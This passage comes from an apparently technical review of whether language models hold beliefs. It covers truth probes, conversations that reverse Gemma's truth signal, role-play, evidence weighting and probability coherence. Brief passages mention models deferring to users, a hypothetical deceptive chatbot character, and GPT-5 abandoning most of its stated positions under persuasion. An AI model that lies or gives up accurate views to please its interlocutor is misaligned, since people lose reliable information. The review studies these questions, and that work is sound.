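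The truth signal does better on accuracy than on Herrmann and Levinstein's other three conditions. Bao and colleagues trained a probe only on simple statements, then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55% of the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe rated true and, the figures imply, only about 20% of those it rejected. What the probe learned therefore carried over to a different task. It could still be tracking a substitute for truth, such as what most people accept, because a trivia quiz's answer key can't distinguish the two.

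The evidence for coherence is much weaker than the success on negation suggests. AUROC measures only whether true statements score higher than false ones. A probe that gave 0.9 to every true statement and 0.8 to every false one would have a perfect AUROC, but its outputs for a statement and its negation would sum to 1.7 instead of 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also ranked statements joined by "and" or "or" better than chance, and did better with "and" on three of the six topics. This is a step towards the richness that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, but it too shows only that the probes rank statements well, not that their probabilities are coherent. CCS probes give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to about 1, but only because they are trained to.

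The truth signal is fairly consistent across plain statements of fact, at least in the middle layers of capable models. But probes that work on these statements often fail when the model is deferring to a user or playing a character, which is when a reliable reading of its beliefs would be most valuable.

The evidence that models use their truth-related representations is the weakest. Steering shows that some truth-related directions affect a model's answers, but it shifts the model towards treating every claim as true, or every claim as false. A belief is about something in particular, so better evidence would come from changing how the model represents the truth of one claim alone, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

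## Conversations that reverse what a model represents as true

Researchers usually train and test truth probes on short prompts, but people often have long conversations with chatbots. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the truth signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as conversations went on. By the end of some conversations, the probe scored false answers about the topic under discussion as more factual than true ones, although it still worked for answers about general science.

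### Scoring both answers to a question

All the test questions had yes-or-no answers. A language model wrote them and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the researchers removed any that were ambiguous. Without this balance, a probe could have done well just by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

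Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. This let them see how the model represents even the answer it would not have given. They trained a linear probe on the general questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and used the probe's score before conversion to a probability.

Their summary measure, the margin, adds up the differences between the scores for the two answers:

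margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)],

where *φ* is the probe's score, *q* is a question, *a*⁺ is its factual answer and *a*⁻ is the other one. Take two questions about chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as centres of energy in the body. The questions and scores here are invented.

| Question (factual answer) | Scores before: factual, other | Difference | Scores after: factual, other | Difference |
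|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a blood test detect a blocked chakra? (No) | 2, −1 | 3 | −1, 1 | −2 |
| Are chakras a spiritual idea and not an organ? (Yes) | 1, −1 | 2 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Margin | | 5 | | −3 |

A margin near zero usually means that the probe does not separate the answers, while a strongly negative margin means that it separates them but in the wrong direction. Because the margin is a sum, it can be negative even when the probe gets some questions right, as differences of −4 and 1 would also give −3.

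### Opposite day

In the simplest test, the user told Gemma that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of each real answer. Two sample questions with reversed answers followed. The margin on science questions held out of the probe's training fell sharply after the instruction and turned negative after the samples. A probe for ethical judgments also reversed, and both kinds of probe reversed in another model, Qwen3 14B. Gemma answered 99% of general questions correctly with no earlier conversation and 11.8% correctly on opposite day.

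A short game is unlikely to have changed Gemma's beliefs about sound. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day prompts among the training examples, still labelled by what was true. They found a direction that fit both kinds of example, tracking the facts whichever answer the prompt called for. Gemma's activations therefore still distinguished true answers from false ones while it was giving the false ones.

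### Consciousness and chakras

In the main experiments, the researchers applied the retrained probe to two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each one as though Gemma had produced the chatbot's side, then added the test questions.

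In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic turned negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity ("Are you a large language model?") | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
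| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret because the answer key for the other conversation assumes that the model has no qualia, which some philosophers would dispute. Results on the general questions stayed steady partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe did well on those questions in these same conversations. But the contrast between general and topical questions was similar at the other layers where the probe worked.

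Ravfogel and colleagues found that false statements lower a model's confidence in the true statements that follow. A general drop in confidence cannot explain these results, because Gemma still got 95% of the general facts right.

Lampinen and colleagues then held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The reversal was much the same, so it does not depend on whether the model produced the chatbot's statements or only read them. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may be worse at following a long conversation.

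The readings could also change back quickly. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin soon began to swing back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the chatbot has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its answers, and the chatbot criticises them. The margin rose substantially but stayed below zero.

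Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. A user-requested story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did.

A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. The researchers used the activations just before the answer to find the direction that best predicted whether the right answer was yes. Pushing Gemma's activations along this direction made it more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation. These activations come from a different point in the text than the ones used to calculate the margin, so the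 experiment does not show that the reversed representations caused the reversed answers.

### Whether Gemma's beliefs changed

One explanation of the reversal is that Gemma's beliefs about chakras changed. Another is that its activations represent what its current character would consider true. A third is that the probe tracks something that usually goes along with truth, and never measured belief.

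Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation based on characters, which comes from an earlier paper on chatbots in general, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In it, Shanahan (who also worked on the Gemma study), McDonell and Reynolds argued that a model trained to predict text will continue a dialogue as its characters would. A chatbot's hidden opening prompt usually describes a helpful assistant, so the model writes what such an assistant would say. Each new message adds to the description, so a user can gradually turn the assistant into a different character.

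On this account, the model does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks the model to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no beliefs in the literal sense, though it can play a character who has them. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions, they would describe it as playing a truthful, knowledgeable person in 2018. They also suggest ways to tell kinds of falsehood apart. A made-up answer should vary when the user regenerates it, whereas an answer based on outdated information should stay the same. A deceptive character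 may also give a steady answer, but it should tell different lies to listeners who know different things.

These tests don't show whether a steady answer reflects a belief of the model or only of the character. A dispositionalist might see no difference between the two if the model plays the same well-informed assistant in nearly every conversation, because the model would then have most of the dispositions that make up the belief. Shanahan and colleagues' account is mainly about models before post-training, and they say it is unclear how well it applies afterwards. The Gemma model in these experiments had been through post-training.

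The two-sided argument is the best evidence that the readings depend on the role the model is playing. The readings change each time the speaker changes, which a settled belief should not do, since both sides' arguments remain in the context throughout. The weaker effect of stories also fits this explanation, because a narrator doesn't have to share the characters' views.

A fault in the probe is harder to rule out. Its success on general questions, such as the one about sound in a vacuum, shows that long conversations do not break it altogether. But on the topic of the conversation, it could still be tracking which answer fits what the chatbot has been saying. Retraining on opposite-day prompts ruled out only one such substitute for truth. Researchers could extend the method by training a probe on many role-play conversations, with answers labelled by the facts, and testing it on a conversation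 about a new topic. If the probe read that topic correctly, Gemma would have kept track of the truth while playing along. If no such probe worked, a real change of belief would become more plausible, though a better probe might still exist.

Behaviour can also help separate the explanations. If a conversation had changed a belief, the model should defend the new view when challenged and use it to answer other questions, even after it stops playing the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined truth probes with such tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and collected false statements that each figure would probably have accepted. For Darwin, one was that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

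When a prompt told the model to be one of these people, it answered every question about its identity in character. But the probe scored the falsehoods that the person would have accepted only slightly higher than other falsehoods, and far below true statements. In the challenge test, the researchers had the model assert a claim and then told it that many experts disagree. The reported figures are for a version lightly fine-tuned on in-character answers, which stood by 14% of the falsehoods its character would have accepted, compared with 65% of the true statements the character would have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. Heavier training shifted the probe's scores more, but a conversation cannot change the model's weights.

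Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model can play a character without its truth signal reversing, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found a reversal. One possible reason is that an instruction to be Darwin is openly a pretence, like a story. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's readings also changed little when it was given up to 32 biographical answers that hinted at a person without naming them. It may matter more that the chatbot itself repeatedly asserts the false claims in the chakras conversation. The two studies also used different models, probes and kinds of question, so a fair comparison would need to test both kinds of role-play in one model.

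### New evidence and irrelevant context

A model should change its beliefs during a conversation when someone presents good evidence. But the chakras conversation consists mainly of a chatbot making unusual claims. The added exchange that partly undid its effect revealed that the chatbot was being evaluated and showed it criticizing its own answers. Neither provides much independent evidence about chakras, but both are very useful for predicting what the chatbot will say next, which the model learned to do in pretraining.

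The distinction is less clear for moral and political opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after various tasks. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% after reading long political texts. The researchers assigned each debater a side but no character, so some debaters may have been keeping to the side they were given. When GPT-5 had no assigned side and another model tried to persuade it, it changed 72.7% of its positions when the other model offered information and 64.4% when it cited prominent people. These figures can't show how much of the change was reasonable, because the questions have no agreed answers and a prominent person's view can sometimes be evidence.

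Changing the order of the evidence gives a cleaner test. Suppose a binder is equally likely to be in the upper or the lower cabinet. One report is four times as likely if the binder is in the upper cabinet, and an independent report is twice as likely if it is in the lower one. Conditionalization multiplies the odds by each factor, so the odds for the upper cabinet become 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, a probability of two-thirds. Reversing the reports gives the same result. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function, always reached the same final state from the same data, but a language model doing the same task could end up with different estimates when the order changed.

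In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two sources disagree, for example about which cabinet holds a binder. They changed one feature at a time and measured how many percentage points each change shifted the models' choices. To test order, they swapped the positions of the two reports in the prompt without changing any stated times. To test timing, they moved the time a report described from before the last trusted record to after it. To test the sources' track records, they swapped which source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and which had been right in four.

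| Model | Effect of order in the prompt | Effect of event time | Effect of the sources' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | 52.3 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +39.4 | 17.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | 68.2 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | 25.3 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

A negative order effect means the model favoured the later report in the prompt, and a positive one means it favoured the earlier report. Order made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol, which relied on the timing and the sources' records. Claude Opus 4.7 was also nearly unaffected by order, but it used timing and records much less, so a small order effect does not show that a model weighs evidence well. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.2% of the time, but the records hardly affected its choices. Information can therefore be available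 to a model without influencing its judgment, as with the probe results in the opening section.

Zhang and colleagues found that inserting text irrelevant to the case just before the final question reduced Qwen3.5-27B's order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points across the full set of scenarios. Restating the relevant facts there instead reduced it to 6.6 points. The model was always right when a trusted record settled the question, so order mattered only when the evidence left room for doubt.

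A claim that begins "Someone said that" deserves less weight than the same claim stated as fact. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that this phrase reduced the average change in three models' probabilities by 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points, which looks like reasonable caution. But the phrase also made the probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, in 22.1% of cases instead of 16.3% for one model. Doubt about a source does not normally turn its report into evidence for the opposite.

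## Whether a model's probability judgments agree with one another

A model might say in one conversation that a claim is 70% likely and, in others, give probabilities that together imply it is 62% likely. These numbers conflict whether or not the claim is true. The experiments in the previous section changed what a model had read before a question. Most of the tests below keep the evidence the same and change only the question, so they test the condition that Herrmann and Levinstein call coherence.

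### The law of total probability

Suppose that *X* is "the shipment arrives on time" and *z* is "the port is open". The law of total probability says that

P(*X*) = P(*z*) × P(*X* given *z*) + P(not *z*) × P(*X* given not *z*).

If a model gives a port a 0.6 chance of being open, and a shipment a 0.9 chance of arriving on time if the port is open and 0.2 if it isn't, then its overall probability of an on-time arrival should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the model gives 0.70 instead, its answer differs from that by 8 percentage points. The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, because the model could remove it either by lowering 0.70 to 0.62 or by raising its probability that the port is open to about 0.71.

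Researchers often measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. A probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85 and a probability of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49, so the gap for this model is about 0.36.

Potash (2026) gave this test to seven current models in *Latent Coherence*. One motive was Scientist AI, a system proposed by the research organisation LawZero. It could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and its training would penalise disagreement between the two answers. Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models' answers already agree in this way.

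The model gave each probability in a separate conversation, because if it could see its earlier answers, it could calculate a number to fit them. One item concerns an invented textile plant that may close. In the prompt, careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also gives the sources' past records and their current reports, including one from the Vigoum Gazette that the plant will stay open. The model has to estimate four probabilities: that the plant will close (the correct answer is 0.307), that the Gazette is careful (0.258), that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful (0.114), and that it will close if the Gazette is careless (0.374). The correct answers fit the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

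Potash used four families of items: items about news sources, fault diagnoses with three possible causes, tables of results from which the model had to predict a treatment's effect, and compound claims, which are true only if several smaller claims are. The compound claims came from a fact-checking collection, with invented names so that no model could answer from memory. Every family except the tables had one version that stated each probability as a number and another that used only words such as "usually".

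| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent part, with 95% interval | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
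| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The best models were close to coherent, but some of that agreement is weak evidence about their beliefs. When the prompt stated every number, no model had an average gap above 0.055 on the items about sources and faults, but two correct calculations will agree whatever the model believed beforehand. The verbal versions are more informative because the model has to choose a number for "usually" and a compatible one in the next conversation. On verbal fault diagnoses, six of the seven models still had gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11. Verbal compound claims were much harder, with gaps from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so turning words into numbers is not the main difficulty.

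A model can also get each component probability right and still fail to combine them. One table covered 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. The question was how likely a battery picked at random would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. Of the 196 slowly charged batteries, 132 kept their capacity, or 67.35%. But most of the 196 came from the older line, where the rate was 79%, against 39% for the newer line. The correct answer is 60.5%, which weights the two rates by each line's share of all 300 batteries. In separate conversations, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the correct shares and rates, but when asked the question directly, it answered 67.35%.

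### Unstable answers and stable conflicts

A gap can arise because a model's answers change with the wording of the question, or because its judgments conflict under any wording. To separate the two causes, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the gaps for an item are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average zero, and the model's answers are only unstable. If the gaps are +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3, they average 0.4, and the judgments conflict in all three wordings.

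The persistent part in the table is the typical size of these averages after a correction for noise. If *r̄* is an item's average gap and *σ*² is the variance between wordings, then

persistent part = √(average of *r̄*² − *σ*²/3).

The formula subtracts *σ*²/3 because an average over three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap and similar noise, but the part of the gap that persisted across wordings was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over several wordings should therefore help GLM more, though the two models' intervals overlap. In most models, the persistent conflicts differed from item to item. Where there was an overall tendency, its direction varied between models. Claude Haiku's direct answers were on average higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini's were lower. The models therefore do not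 seem to share a bias, and no single correction would fix the conflicts.

Incoherence was a useful warning of error. Within every model, items with larger gaps tended to have less accurate direct answers (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order). The average error on items with a gap above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times the error on items with a gap of 0.1 or less, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had only two and four items with gaps that large. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if the direct answer is far from the one that the other answers imply, they can't both be near the truth. But two answers can also agree and both be wrong. A gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. Among items with a gap above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

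Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. When a model reasoned for longer on one wording of a question than on another, its answers were no more or less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13, none clearly different from zero. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, but this is much weaker evidence because models differ in many other ways.

These results come from one author and a small sample. The average gaps are based on 90 items and the persistent parts on 57. The models also ran at different reasoning-effort settings. Four used medium, GLM and DeepSeek used high because they have no medium setting, and Grok used low to save money. The order of the models in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain. For instance, DeepSeek was significantly more coherent than Claude Haiku but did not differ significantly from any other model.

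### A claim and its opposite

Other researchers have tested simpler rules, such as the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either event alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that three of five models never broke this rule on 50 English questions, and that the worst broke it 10% of the time. Models, at least smaller ones, have had more trouble giving a claim and its opposite probabilities that sum to 1.

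*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether models' probability judgments agree with one another, using 160 questions that each had three possible answers, exactly one of which applied. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence makes another definitely true, definitely false or neither. For each answer, the researchers asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They obtained two sets of probabilities from Qwen, one from the chances it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word and one from numbers they asked it to write.

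| | Jev | Qwen, next-word probabilities | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum for a statement and its negation | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs where both got less than 0.5 (of 480) | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs where both got more than 0.5 (of 480) | 31 | 4 | 47 |

Qwen often rejects both a statement and its negation when researchers take its judgments from its next-word probabilities, but it is more likely to accept both when they use the numbers it writes. So part of the incoherence comes from how the researchers read the probability.

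Jev did best here but failed another test. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each question, so their probabilities should sum to 1 whichever label is right, but Jev's summed to 1.14 on average. A model could pass all these tests by always giving one third to a label and two thirds to its negation, so coherence alone doesn't demonstrate knowledge.

Li and colleagues did not test ordinary rewording, so some of the gaps may have nothing to do with the logic of "not". Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested rewording on three small open models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They described situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and asked about each outcome in separate conversations, using two sentences with the same meaning for each. Switching to the opposite outcome produced a discrepancy two to ten times as large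 as the change from rewording. Negation was not the main cause, since most of the test described both outcomes without it, and one of the models was more consistent when the second description used "not".

Averaging can make a model's conflicting probabilities consistent. If a model gives 0.7 to "the token is red" and 0.5 to "the token is blue", and those are the only two colors, its second answer implies 0.5 for red. A program can average 0.7 and 0.5 to get 0.6 for red, which leaves 0.4 for blue. In simulations where each answer fed into later questions, this lowered the average error for all three models. However, the method forces the probabilities to sum to 1, so they are not evidence that the model's credences were coherent before averaging.

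Incoherence can also be measured by how much money a model would lose if it bet on its own probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, and treats these as fair prices in dollars for two tickets, each of which pays $1 if its outcome occurs. A bookmaker can sell the model both tickets for $1.30, pay out $1 whatever happens and keep 30 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns. The profit grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it about ten times as large. These results and Potash's findings on compound claims suggest that a model's success on a single probability rule is a poor guide to how consistent a larger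 set of its judgments is.

### How well a belief survives alongside others

All these tests use a model's answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead used probes to class statements as true, false or neither in 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025. The examples of "neither" were statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The researchers counted a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe classed it as true, and counted the model as having suspended judgment if the probe classed it as "neither".

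The study tested whether a belief holds up when the model considers it together with other claims that it does not reject. For example, a model might give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway would then be more fragile than the probability suggests. For each belief *P* and each other claim *x* that the model did not reject, the researchers ran a probe on the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The belief's stability is the share of these claims for which the probability that the sentence is true stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the model's beliefs on that subject. A belief that stays above it for three of four other claims has a stability of 0.75.

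The definition is a graded version of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief should remain probable given anything else the person does not reject. Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, while the graded version distinguishes a belief that fails it once from one that nearly always fails it.

Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for *P*, *x* and "Given *x*, *P*" were coherent. In the logic they used, "Given *x*, *P*" is neither true nor false when *x* is false, so it can't be more likely to be true than *P* is. The logic imposes four such limits, and at most 0.21% of the pairs met all four for any model and subject. But the probabilities were much closer to coherent than this figure suggests. Making them coherent typically required changing each one by 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for definitions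 of words.

The low rate of exact coherence is not very informative, because a tiny measurement error can break a limit when a probability is close to 0 or 1. But the short distances may make the models look more coherent than they are. The researchers trained the probe for "Given *x*, *P*" on labels that followed the same logic, so some of the near-coherence could come from the labels rather than from the models. The CCS probes in the section on truth signals raised a similar problem. Dies and colleagues describe the probe readings as estimates of support, not as direct observations of a credence inside the model.

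Stability was somewhat related to behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly above zero in only 11. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile across different models. That could reflect how models organise the subject, or features of the test statements that affect every probe in the same way.

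### Which number is the model's credence

Before calling a model's credences incoherent, a researcher has to decide which numbers are its credences. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to read them from next-token probabilities. The obstacle is that those probabilities apply to words, whereas a credence applies to a whole claim. Their solution, the Minimal Assent Connection, is to ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and compare the model's probability of agreeing with its probability of disagreeing:

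credence in *p* = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

Agreement includes "yes", "sure" and every other plain form of assent. Suppose a model gives these a total probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents 0.2, and replies that avoid the question the remaining 0.2. Its credence is the probability of agreement divided by the combined probability of agreement and disagreement, or 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Without the division, a model that often declines to answer would seem to have low credence in every claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" so that they can check whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

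The definition applies to any claim and to any model whose next-token probabilities are available. It doesn't force the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1, so a model can fail that test. But it captures only "revealed belief", and it would give the wrong credences for a model that lies.

Asking a model for a number is simpler, and it suits models that reason before they answer, because once a model has written a conclusion, its next-token probabilities probably reflect mainly that conclusion. But a written "0.9" is a statement about a probability, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that believing something strongly is different from believing that its probability is high. Written probabilities can also be crude. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 70% of Qwen's were either 0.05 or 0.95.

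Their next-word reading of Qwen is close to a simplified version of this definition that counts only "yes" and "no". By that standard, the model has low credence in both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs, compared with 2% when credence is taken from the numbers it writes. Because the two methods disagree, either at least one of them is inaccurate or the model has no single credence in each claim. The next section considers which number, if either, guides the model's decisions.

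### Whether incoherence is a fault

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if no standard of rationality applies to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if it breaks a standard that does apply. They argue that standards of rationality apply to some language models but not others, depending on their training.

They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, but not for every state that represents the world. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, you haven't made a mistake just because it is false, but you have if you believe it. In a model that has only been through pretraining, they argue, an internal state is correct if it helps to predict text. Such a model might contain an accurate picture of the world, but only because that helps it predict text, and a simpler, false picture that predicted text better would be correct by the same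 standard. These models would then have no beliefs, and their internal states would not need to be coherent. Coherence could even make their predictions worse, because the text they have to predict contradicts itself, whereas people learn from a world that does not.

Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. If training keeps some internal states because they help the model to be truthful, truth becomes part of their function, and they can be beliefs. A model connected to a camera, or one trained on text its developers chose because it was true, could meet the same standard.

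Logical consistency then matters because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on the philosopher James Joyce's proof that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out. The earlier credences of 0.7 in red and 0.5 in blue are an example. If error is the squared distance from the truth, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, their total error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if the token is red and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it is blue. The averaged credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have lower totals in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. The proof partly answers Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about applying rules made for agents who act on their credences, because it assumes only that the model aims at accuracy, not that it bets or acts.

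The argument about pretraining is less secure. Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with natural selection counts against it, because the same reasoning would judge human representations by whether they aid reproduction, so they would not be beliefs either. If an animal's internal state can have the function of being true because accuracy helped the animal survive, a model's state might have that function because accuracy helped the model predict text. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument about post-training too, which is that human feedback rewards what raters think is true. Rewards checked by a program come closer to rewarding truth.

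Even if the standard applies, a model may not meet it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird would also say that blackbirds have wings. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were about as consistent as versions that had only been pretrained. Instruction tuning need not reward truthfulness, so this is only weak evidence that post-training leaves coherence unchanged.

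Hofweber and colleagues also argue that any failure is hard to interpret. A contradiction could mean that a model falls short of rationality, or that it has learned accurately from contradictory text, a cause discussed in the section on artificial text. They suggest training models on text whose consistency researchers control. Potash's items avoid much of the problem more easily, because the plants, pumps and newspapers are invented and all the evidence is in the prompt. The conflicts in the models' judgments therefore cannot come from conflicting claims about those things in the training text.

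People break the same rules too. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. According to support theory, a later account of human judgment, people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite sum to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities sum to more than 1. Jev shows this pattern, while Qwen's next-word probabilities show the reverse. Support theory also predicts that people find "it is *B* or *C*" more likely than "it is not *A*", even when the two mean the same, but both models found "it is not *A*" more likely. One explanation for people's incoherence is that they judge probabilities from a few samples they call to mind.

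Herrmann and Levinstein's graded standard allows for such lapses in people, so gaps of a few percentage points are a poor reason to deny that models have beliefs. It is harder to tell from these experiments how far models fall short of people, because neither Potash nor Li and colleagues asked people the same questions. Li and colleagues do cite a comparison with people in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

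## Whether models act on the beliefs they state

If a model's written numbers or its next-word probabilities are its credences, they should guide what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition "use". Researchers can test it without looking inside the model, by comparing its stated beliefs with its choices. So far they have mostly tested written numbers.

### Comparing probabilities with choices

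*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that a stated probability must meet to count as the belief behind a model's decisions. It must reflect all the model's information about the outcome that affects its choice, and the choices must shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and in separate conversations diagnoses 50 of them with it. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, but only 10 of the other 50 do, the first condition fails. The stated 30% is right on average, but the diagnoses separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so they draw on information that the stated probability leaves out.

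This test does not require knowing the model's preferences. One model might diagnose a disease when it states a 10% probability and another only at 60%, and both could pass. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model's answers meet both conditions, its behaviour in that task matches that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated belief. Such an agent tends to choose what it expects to be best by its own preferences, though its choices can be erratic. The proof assumes that those preferences depend only on the choice and the outcome. If they could also depend on a patient's other details, any pattern of choices would count as rational.

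The researchers drew 200 patients from each of four sources: hospital records on heart disease, a US health survey on diabetes, and two statistical models of childhood illness, one for fever and one for crying. In one conversation the language model gave a probability, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. To measure how much information the choices added about the outcome, the researchers trained a program to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone, then gave it the choice as well. The choices added information in all 16 combinations of language model and source.

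| Model | Average fall in prediction error when the choice is added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3 |

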